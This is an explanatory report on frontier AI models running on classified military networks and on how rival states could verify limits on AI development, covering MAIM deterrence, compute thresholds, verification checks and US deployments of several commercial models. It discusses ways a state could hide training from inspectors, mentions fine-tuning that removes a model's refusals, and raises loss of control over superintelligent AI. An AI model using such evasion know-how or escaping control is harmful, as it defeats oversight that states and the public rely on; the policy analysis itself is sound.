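# Frontier AI models on classified networks and the verification of mutual restraint between rival states

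## What would rival states have to check?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a handful of companies build them using very large amounts of computing power. Governments now run versions of these models on classified networks, which hold secret information and have no connection to the public internet. Developers sell some of these versions only to governments. In recent years, researchers have also drafted agreements under which rival states, chiefly the United States and China, would stop AI development short of some limit. A state that accepts a limit wants to know that its rival is keeping to it, but part of the rival's work is secret.

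A model consists largely of parameters (or weights), billions of numbers that determine what output it gives for an input. Training is the computation that creates or changes those numbers. It starts with pre-training on a huge body of text and other data, followed by post-training, in which developers adjust the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of the work they want it to do. Inference means running the finished model. For example, when an analyst asks for a summary of forty cables, the chips compute the answer without changing the parameters. The same chips can do both training and inference.

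Compute means both computing power and the work it does, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, bases its whole verification scheme on compute. A frontier model needs thousands of specialized chips for months, which makes compute easier to track than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms and datasets, which take up very little space.

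Governments have several reasons to hide what they do with AI, and most have nothing to do with cheating. The data may already be secret. The uses may be secret too, because the questions an intelligence service puts to a model reveal what the service does not know. An enemy who learns which images a targeting system misreads can produce them on purpose. A question that quotes an intercepted message exposes the source by showing that someone is listening on that line.

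### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known scheme for restraint between rivals needs no treaty, at least to begin with. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state racing toward superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, endangers every other state, because it may lose control of the AI or, if it keeps control, may gain weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrent. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any such project, and they argue that no state will attempt one because every state can foresee the sabotage.

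Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with spies reading a developer's internal messages. The next steps, in order, are covert attacks that spoil a training run or make chips fail more often, open cyberattacks on data centers and their power plants, and physical strikes. The highest step is threats against targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state strikes first, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. The state must therefore act before its rival has finished, based on an estimate of what is happening inside the rival's buildings.

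The scheme needs transparency because a data center that serves a chatbot to consumers may hold the same equipment as one that trains a model meant to achieve dominance, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare the chatbot from sabotage. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on espionage alone. They model this on the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another's unarmed aircraft fly overhead to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest AI inspectors that would read code on site and report only their conclusions, and formal understandings that states will not fortify large data centers against attack. The comparison with Open Skies is limited because a camera on an aircraft can find a missile but cannot reveal what a chip is computing.

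The proposal also has an internal tension. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt military AI quickly, with secure supplies of drones and AI in both command and control and offensive cyber operations. Yet they also name highly sophisticated cyberattack capability as one of three that deserve particular attention (the others are expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research), and their list of possible superweapons includes a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A military that takes their advice will secretly run powerful models for hacking, and its rival will have to decide from outside whether this is healthy competition or a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this difficulty in a voluntary moratorium, which they dismiss because militaries want precisely the hazardous capabilities and each side would fear the other's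 secret work. They could answer that military use alone doesn't trigger a response and that only an attempt at a strategic monopoly does. That definition is coherent, but it gives an observer no way to tell the two apart.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the two possible mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips, infer a surge toward superintelligence, and sabotage a project that was only meant to build a nationwide cloud service. Or they might overlook a powerful new model design, do nothing, and face a dominant rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such errors threaten any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that red lines can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear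 response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

The example is weak for secret work because outsiders may not notice a training run on a classified network the way everyone notices a blackout. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that finer restrictions require transparency and verification.

### Where the line could run

The rule determines what a verifier has to look for. A compute threshold limits the number of operations that anyone may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling would be lower, at 10²³, for further training of models that existed before the treaty. *How to Catch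 a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them name a ceiling, and those ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

The loosest draft treaty's limit of 10²⁷ operations is a thousand times the strictest draft's 10²⁴. A hall with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual reference chip in this literature, could break the strictest limit in a little over two days. This assumes the chips run at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second each, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for the hall. At that rate it would need more than six years to reach the loosest limit, so the site would hardly count under that draft.

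A compute threshold is useful because a verifier can compare it with hardware, but it is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the limit would achieve what had taken about eighty times as much compute four years earlier.

A capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do, as measured by tests. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest one candidate, the ability to carry out "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which each generation of systems builds the next, as opposed to AI that assists human researchers. Such a rule targets the danger directly, but someone has to run the tests, and testing a classified model means putting a rival's questions to a secret system. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the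 draft treaty, has objected that recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months to years. An inspection regime could work if recursion took months.

The draft treaty as a whole amounts to a full halt in the advance of AI capabilities. Besides limiting compute, Scher and colleagues would forbid research that leads toward superintelligence, including work on better algorithms, and would allow medium-sized training runs only with approved techniques. People could keep using existing models. On a classified network, the analyst could still use a model for her summaries, but ten scientists in the next room working on a new training method would breach the treaty even if they had not yet used any chips. To detect such research, Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.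 They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make detection easier.

### The four checks

Baker and colleagues take two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that must show it is complying, and the verifier is the party that checks. The prover begins by declaring, in confidence, which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for. Whatever it leaves out is undeclared compute. If all the declared work is within the rule and there is no undeclared work, the prover complies, and this gives the verifier four things to establish:

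1. Declared work is what the prover says it is.
2. Declared work obeys the rule.
3. Known data centers do nothing else.
4. No hidden data centers exist.

Suppose the hall with 10,000 chips belongs to an intelligence agency in a state that has agreed to the draft treaty's limits. The agency declares that it runs a finished model to translate and summarize intercepted messages.

The declaration may be false, and the chips may be training a new model. To rule this out, the verifier wants evidence of the computation itself: the model, its inputs and its outputs. For this agency, that evidence includes the intercepts. Baker and colleagues look to confidentiality-preserving verification, in which the verifier checks compliance with a rule while learning as little else as possible.

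The agency may also tell the truth and still break the rule. For example, it might declare that it has fine-tuned an older model on secret material with 3 × 10²³ operations, three times what the draft treaty allows for such models. If the figure is reliable, the verifier only has to compare it with the limit, and learns almost nothing about the material. A rule that limits capabilities would be much harder to verify, because both sides would have secrets to protect. Much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified, so a good test for it may be classified too, and a prover who saw the questions in advance could prepare the model for them.

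Suppose instead that the translation work is real but occupies only nine tenths of the hall. The other tenth, again at half its peak speed, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. To detect this, the verifier compares the number of operations the chips could have performed with the number declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends keeping AI data centers off military installations, where inspections risk exposing other secrets, and away from other power-hungry computing, which would undermine measurements of a whole site's power draw. But a guarded base is the natural place to put classified work.

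Finally, the agency may own a second hall that it never disclosed, which the verifier would have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this check is the first to fail as the permitted amount of compute falls, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

A secret workload in a known building and a secret building are thus different problems, though people often call both "secret AI projects". In a known building, the verifier can ask to count chips, meter the power and post inspectors; what the prover objects to is letting anyone see the content. With an unknown building, the verifier can do none of this and has to rely on satellites, spies and records of chip sales. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership and location of clusters much less sensitive than their use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear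 bases were. Under MAIM, however, disclosing a location also gives a rival a target. An undeclared cluster behind a locked door in a known building is an intermediate case. Baker and colleagues group it with hidden clusters but distinguish it from standalone ones.

A state that cheats needs to defeat only one check and will pick the easiest. Baker and colleagues therefore reckon that the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check. If three checks would each catch it nine times in ten and a fourth only twice in ten, the overall chance is about two in ten. The exception is a state that splits its violation between a corner of a declared hall and a hidden hall, so that neither part is large enough to matter alone. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

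They also note that a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation. That seems fair for a commercial data center, but an intelligence agency that turns inspectors away can offer an innocent explanation that may well be true.

Baker and colleagues limit their checks to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, partly to keep governments from intruding on everyone else's computers. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous on a smaller scale. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which was about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. A single rack of newer chips at an intelligence headquarters would exceed that threshold but be far too small for the four checks to cover.

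## Which frontier models run on classified networks?

Anthropic's Claude has run on American classified networks since 2024. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about nine tenths of its classified systems from Claude to other developers' models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Outsiders can piece this together from company announcements, Pentagon press releases, two lawsuits over Claude, and contracts that journalists obtained by suing the government. These sources show which companies supply the military and roughly how secret the networks are, but seldom which version of a model is used or how many chips it runs on.

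### Impact Levels

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, assigns cloud computing services an Impact Level based on how sensitive the data they handle may be. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* explains that Level 5 is the highest level for unclassified data, much of which the military still keeps from the public. A service needs Level 6 to handle classified data, and Level 7, the strictest, covers top secret material. The level applies to the computing environment, so a model may be approved on one network but not on another. Other federal agencies follow their own security rules.

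GenAI.mil, the best-known military AI service in the United States, runs on an unclassified network. The Pentagon opened the Level 5 portal in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. The Pentagon counted over 1.3 million users in the first five months. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported that the portal had about half a million "power users" by September 2026. These figures don't measure how much classified work the models do.

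### From one supplier to several

In November 2024 Anthropic announced an arrangement with Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. It let American intelligence and defense agencies use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon servers approved for Level 6. The Pentagon began using Claude that year in connection with various military operations, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude also became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and control and for combining intelligence from many sources.

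The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's government-only version of Claude, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two suits against the government. Anthropic announced Claude Gov publicly on June 6, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). By then, agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed it.

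On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The contracts paid for prototypes and did not by themselves put a model on a classified network. When GenAI.mil opened that December, Anthropic was still the only one of the four whose models the military used in classified work.

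The other three reached agreements for classified networks in 2026. On February 23, xAI agreed that the military could use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI's contract amendment is dated February 27 and is among more than 400 pages that journalists obtained under the Freedom of Information Act for The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article also reports a follow-up agreement with Google.

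On May 1, 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The first press release named only seven (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the Pentagon added Oracle in a social media post later that day.

Eight agreements do not mean that eight frontier models run on classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, which supply the computers that other firms' models run on. Reflection, another of the eight, is a young company backed by Nvidia. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether all eight companies were already authorized to operate on classified networks, and the Pentagon did not answer.

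Approval can take a long time even for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's portal on February 9. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added it on August 31 after months of security testing. Grok arrived on the portal the same day. Both models are cleared there for Level 5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon describes the OpenAI product, ChatGPT Mil, as a tool for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration.

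Better evidence that ChatGPT and Grok are used for classified work came ten days later. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the military's classified systems had moved off Anthropic's models, that the Maven and Palantir work had switched months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was defending a switch the Pentagon had ordered, so his comparison should be read with some caution, but it does show that both models are used on Maven.

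The order to remove Claude had allowed 180 days from March 5. The department was slightly late, but it still replaced the model behind most of its classified AI work in about half a year. This matters for verification because a military can change models without changing the building or the chips. If a state declares which model runs in a hall, the declaration may be out of date within months, and an inspector who finds a different model there may only have found a change of supplier. Michael wants several suppliers so that the Pentagon can keep up as the leading model changes.

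Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the Pentagon launched a pilot program in October that will use AI to manage the classification of sensitive material. In the autumn, the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new name marks no technical milestone. The office's website now lists only two officials, and spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. A rival watching for superintelligence projects under MAIM would need to know that this office has only changed its name.

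### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute that led to Claude's removal from these networks began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal. The District Court found that in the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on the portal and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause, which extended the dispute to classified work.

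Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Pentagon held that the law already sets the limits and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. In a March 2 memorandum, Michael also argued on security grounds that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behavior during a military operation.

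On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. He had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic sued in two courts because the designation rests on two laws.

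The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has deployed it. By then the government had largely dropped its claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

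A week later, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported that the Pentagon maintained the designation still applied. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology, and that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the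 court will probably agree to, but the request was still pending on November 20.

Meanwhile, the government kept working with Anthropic on one model, Mythos, which the company announced in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity. Several agencies received it, and the District Court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, the main American eavesdropping agency, had begun deploying it. The reports don't establish whether Mythos ran on a classified network.

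The argument about secret alterations also bears on verification. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it for operations, but the Pentagon maintained that it could not trust the result. The judge saw nothing in the government's evidence to explain why such tests would fall short. But if the Pentagon is right, a foreign inspector with less access would find it at least as hard to establish what a secret model can do.

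### How the government-only versions differ

Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses less often when users give it classified material, understands intelligence and defense documents better, is more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interprets cybersecurity data better. It also says the models went through the same safety testing as its other models. The announcement gives no measurements for any of these claims.

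Commercial models refuse many requests that sound dangerous, which gets in the way of some government work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the agency's access to suit its work. A test of the commercial version could therefore miss answers that the government-only version would give.

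According to the court record, commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for military customers was also looser, and as of January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Ordinary contract terms therefore allowed the kind of cyberattack work that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to watch.

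Anthropic could not enforce even the two limits it fought over, because they existed only in writing. It cannot read the military's prompts, and it cannot change a deployed model or shut it down. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A verifier could therefore learn very little from Anthropic about what the government does with Claude.

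According to the same court record, a deployed Claude model is static and does not receive updates like ordinary software. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. On this evidence, the classified Claude deployment ran inference, and Anthropic did the training elsewhere. The evidence covers only Anthropic's role, so it does not rule out that an agency trains its own models.

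OpenAI's arrangement could leave the company better informed. Its February 27 amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of that section's text before releasing the document. The documents The Intercept received on Google and xAI contain no such section, but they don't include those companies' classified agreements.

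The contracts also mention "OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one version defines these as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this version was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the document was not the final version. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. Neither party has produced the signed text, and the passage under the same heading in the February 27 amendment is blacked out. The draft is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted this wording, but weak evidence that the signed contract includes it.

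All four 2025 contracts provide for the military and the companies to share information with each other. The military may give the companies test datasets for its own tasks and briefings on operations and threats. The companies brief the military on how their models perform and what they expect future models to do. The stated aim includes "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Developers may therefore do some of the work of adapting models to military needs in their own buildings, and a verifier who sorted data centers into civilian and military could look for it in the wrong place.

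Government versions are not always better than what the public can buy. An official who uses GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, told Vincent that twenty minutes with commercial Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The portal had no API to let other software call a model, and the official could not use it inside an email inbox. Conditions on the secret networks may be different.

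### Other countries

The evidence outside the United States is much thinner. For China, it consists mostly of tenders, patents, research papers and trade show exhibits. Reuters reviewed such material in October 2025 and found a dozen tenders from that year in which units of the People's Liberation Army mentioned DeepSeek models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, showed a military vehicle that it presented as running on DeepSeek. Tenders and exhibits show what units hoped to buy and what manufacturers hoped to sell, but they do not establish that a model is in service on a classified network.

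DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters. A military can copy them onto an isolated network without a contract and without telling the developer, so such a deployment may leave no paperwork of the kind that exposed the American ones. This is also true of American open-weight models. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, an assistant they had built on Meta's Llama to answer military questions.

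Chinese scholars have more public information about American military AI than American scholars have about China's. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a commentary on the subject, could take the eight companies, the two Impact Levels and the stated purposes directly from the Pentagon's announcement. An American writing a similar commentary on China would have to start with procurement tenders.

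France is more open about its supplier. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral AI that gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The ministry also opened a supercomputer for classified AI work near Paris in 2025. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that Mistral's models handle secret data. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google in September 2025 for a cloud with no connection to the public internet, but a contract for cloud capacity doesn't show which models run on that cloud.

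The most striking foreign report is the one that describes training a model. In March 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had built a language model from intercepted Arabic conversations. The report relies on journalists' sources, and a state that wanted to check it would have no official document to start from.

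| Model | Network | Source | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude Gov | US classified networks, through Palantir and other partners | Anthropic; District Court | Number of chips; which operations; whether the last tenth has moved |
| Mythos | National Security Agency, network undisclosed | District Court, citing news reports | Whether it runs on a classified network |
| OpenAI models | US classified networks, including Maven | The Intercept; Vincent | Versions; refusal settings; terms of oversight |
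| Grok | US classified networks, including Maven | Vincent | Version; contract terms |
| Gemini | GenAI.mil (Level 5); agreement for Levels 6 and 7 | DefenseScoop | Whether secret use has begun |
| ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok | GenAI.mil (Level 5) | Vincent | How they differ from the versions on secret networks |
| Models from Reflection and Nvidia | Agreements for Levels 6 and 7 | War Department | Which models, and whether any has approval |
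| DeepSeek and Qwen | Chinese military, networks undisclosed | Reuters | Whether the tenders led to working systems |
| Mistral's models | French armed forces | French armed forces ministry | Whether they handle classified data |
| Unit 8200's own model | Israeli military intelligence | The Guardian and partners | Size; compute used; whether it is in service |

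## Can work on a classified network push a model past an agreed threshold?

Work on a classified network can push a model past an agreed compute threshold, but the classified work that outsiders know about uses far too little compute to do so. Running a finished model doesn't change it, and fine-tuning one on secret material takes little compute. Only large-scale reinforcement learning or training from scratch could cross the threshold, and whether either would depends on where the threshold is set and how many chips the agency has.

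### Counting operations

Engineers estimate the compute for training as 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Inference, or running a model, takes about 2 × N operations per token: one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6 × N per token because the chips also work backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which adds about four operations per parameter. Many frontier models use only some of their parameters for any one token, in which case N counts only those active parameters.

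If an agency fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens of secret reports, the training takes 6 × 100 billion × 1 billion, or 6 × 10²⁰, operations. That is about 1/170,000 of 10²⁶, a threshold toward the upper end of the range that draft agreements propose, and about 1/170 of 10²³, the strict draft treaty's ceiling for further training of older models. The table applies the same formulas to everything an agency might do with this model.

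| Work | Example | Operations | Can it raise general capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying finished weights in | One or two terabytes of data | Almost none | No, but the network gains a complete model |
| Inference | Summary of forty cables (31,000 tokens) | 6 × 10¹⁵ | Not the model's own |
| Adding tools and documents | 20,000 extra tokens per question | 4 × 10¹⁵ | Not the model's own, but the whole system can do more |
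| Fine-tuning on classified data | 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | Usually very little |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | 640 billion tokens of practice attempts | 5 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Training from scratch | 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

### What each kind of work does to the model

Copying a trained model onto a classified network takes almost no computing power, yet it probably adds more to the network's capabilities than any later work there. If the model's original training broke a limit, the verifier would have to find the breach at the developer's data center. A training limit doesn't restrict copying, so rivals worried about which models a military possesses need a separate rule about possession.

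A data hall with 10,000 H100 chips, running only inference at 40 percent of peak speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months without breaching a limit on training. A verifier who knew only the total number of operations could not tell whether the hall had complied.

Agencies can also give a model secret documents without training it on them. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes systems in which software searches a secure library for passages relevant to the analyst's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Many of these systems delete the exchange when the session ends. An analyst who works on Iraq gets a library about Iraq, and the model can't reveal secrets about China to her because it was never given those files. The extra compute goes to processing the passages, which takes about ten seconds on one H100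 for 20,000 tokens.

Tools also add capability. A model that can run code, check the result and try again can finish jobs that it couldn't finish in a chat window, even with the same parameters. A capability threshold therefore has to specify which tools the model has during the test. Claude seems to have had limited tools in classified use. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that its deployment was more like a chatbot than an agent acting freely, and that it had no connection to anything that could, for example, fire a weapon. This could change quickly. In July 2026 the Pentagon was teaching sailors to build AI agents, though an official told Vincent in September that the unclassified portal still didn't allow it.

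Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model the vocabulary, formats and facts of a particular job. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its chips. But a short round of fine-tuning can also remove a model's habit of refusing, which exposes abilities it already had. And if the secret material is itself dangerous, such as weapons designs, a small amount of training could carry a model past a capability threshold while using a negligible share of the compute allowed under any compute threshold.

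Reinforcement learning is much more likely to raise general capability. The developer gives the model problems whose answers software can check, such as those in mathematics or programming, has it attempt each one many times, and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers used this method to turn chatbots into models that reason through long problems. Suppose an agency gives its model a million problems and has it make 64 attempts at each, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt. Writing the attempts takes 1.3 × 10²³ operations, and learning from them takes another 3.8 × 10²³. A thousand H100s would finish in about two weeks. The total is about five times the strict draft treaty's 10²³ limit but only 1/200 of 10²⁶. Military problems suit the method well, because software can check whether an attempt to break into a test network succeeded. A model trained this way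 would probably also become a better programmer.

Training from scratch takes the most compute, and an agency that can copy a finished commercial model onto a classified network has little reason to do it. An agreement could change that if it made companies stop training openly. A government that wanted to continue would then look for a place where inspectors couldn't go, and a classified network would be an obvious choice.

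### The Pentagon's plan to train on secrets

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data, according to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Previously, the companies' models could process classified documents but were not trained on them. Under the plan, information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become part of the model. The Decoder adds that the training would take place in accredited data centers, using a copy of the model, and that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would need security clearances to see the data. The Pentagon intended to test the approach on unclassified data first.

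The plan met criticism because intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, and each analyst may read only what her job requires. Access controls can keep her from opening a document, but they can't restrict access to what a model has stored in its parameters. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares documents for AI systems, told German that an analyst of Iraq might get such a model to name secret agents in Asia. An agency that wanted to keep its compartments would have to train a separate version for each. A hundred versions, at 6 × 10²⁰ operations each, would take 6 × 10²² operations, which is still below the strictest limit on further training.

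By this estimate, the plan would not push a model past a compute threshold if it involves only fine-tuning. But the reports give no compute figures, and "training" could also include reinforcement learning. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* describes the results as separate versions for military use, which would fit either. A rival would want to know how many operations the Pentagon intends to use, and the Pentagon could publish an upper limit without revealing anything about the data.

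### How many chips it takes

Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 100 days requires about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. According to a footnote to Nvidia's specifications (2024), that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half of the multiplications, and ordinary training gets half the speed. A verifier who used the advertised figure would overestimate a hall's capacity by a factor of two.

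Chips also spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent utilization, slightly below the 50 percent assumed earlier for the hall, one H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run needs about 29,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. A reasonable allowance is 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, or about 40 megawatts for the site.

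Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, makes these numbers much smaller. Nvidia lists it at 4,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 17,500 trillion in 8-bit, both without sparsity. The company puts 40,000 of the chips in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Chip and number format | Chips for 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
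| Rubin, 16-bit | 7,200 | 18 megawatts |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1,700 | 4 megawatts |

The table assumes 40 percent utilization throughout, which may be optimistic for 8-bit training. Under that assumption, using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic shortens the time needed to reach the limit by a factor of more than four. An inspector who counted 1,700 Rubin chips and assumed 16-bit arithmetic would conclude that the site needed more than a year, when it might need about three months. An agreement that counts operations therefore has to specify how to count them at different precisions.

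A single rack of 72 Rubin chips would reach the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ operations, in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic or about 23 days with 8-bit. Verifying that limit would therefore mean accounting for any classified site with even one modern rack.

### What the classified networks have

In the spring of 2026, American intelligence agencies did not have enough modern chips even to run the newest models. They run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Officials told the reporters that the CIA, the National Security Agency and others could not test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT because they required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Those chips need large power supplies and liquid cooling. The White House had approved a secret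 request for $9 billion, which Congress still had to approve, and the administration was moving $800 million from other budgets to buy computing capacity sooner.

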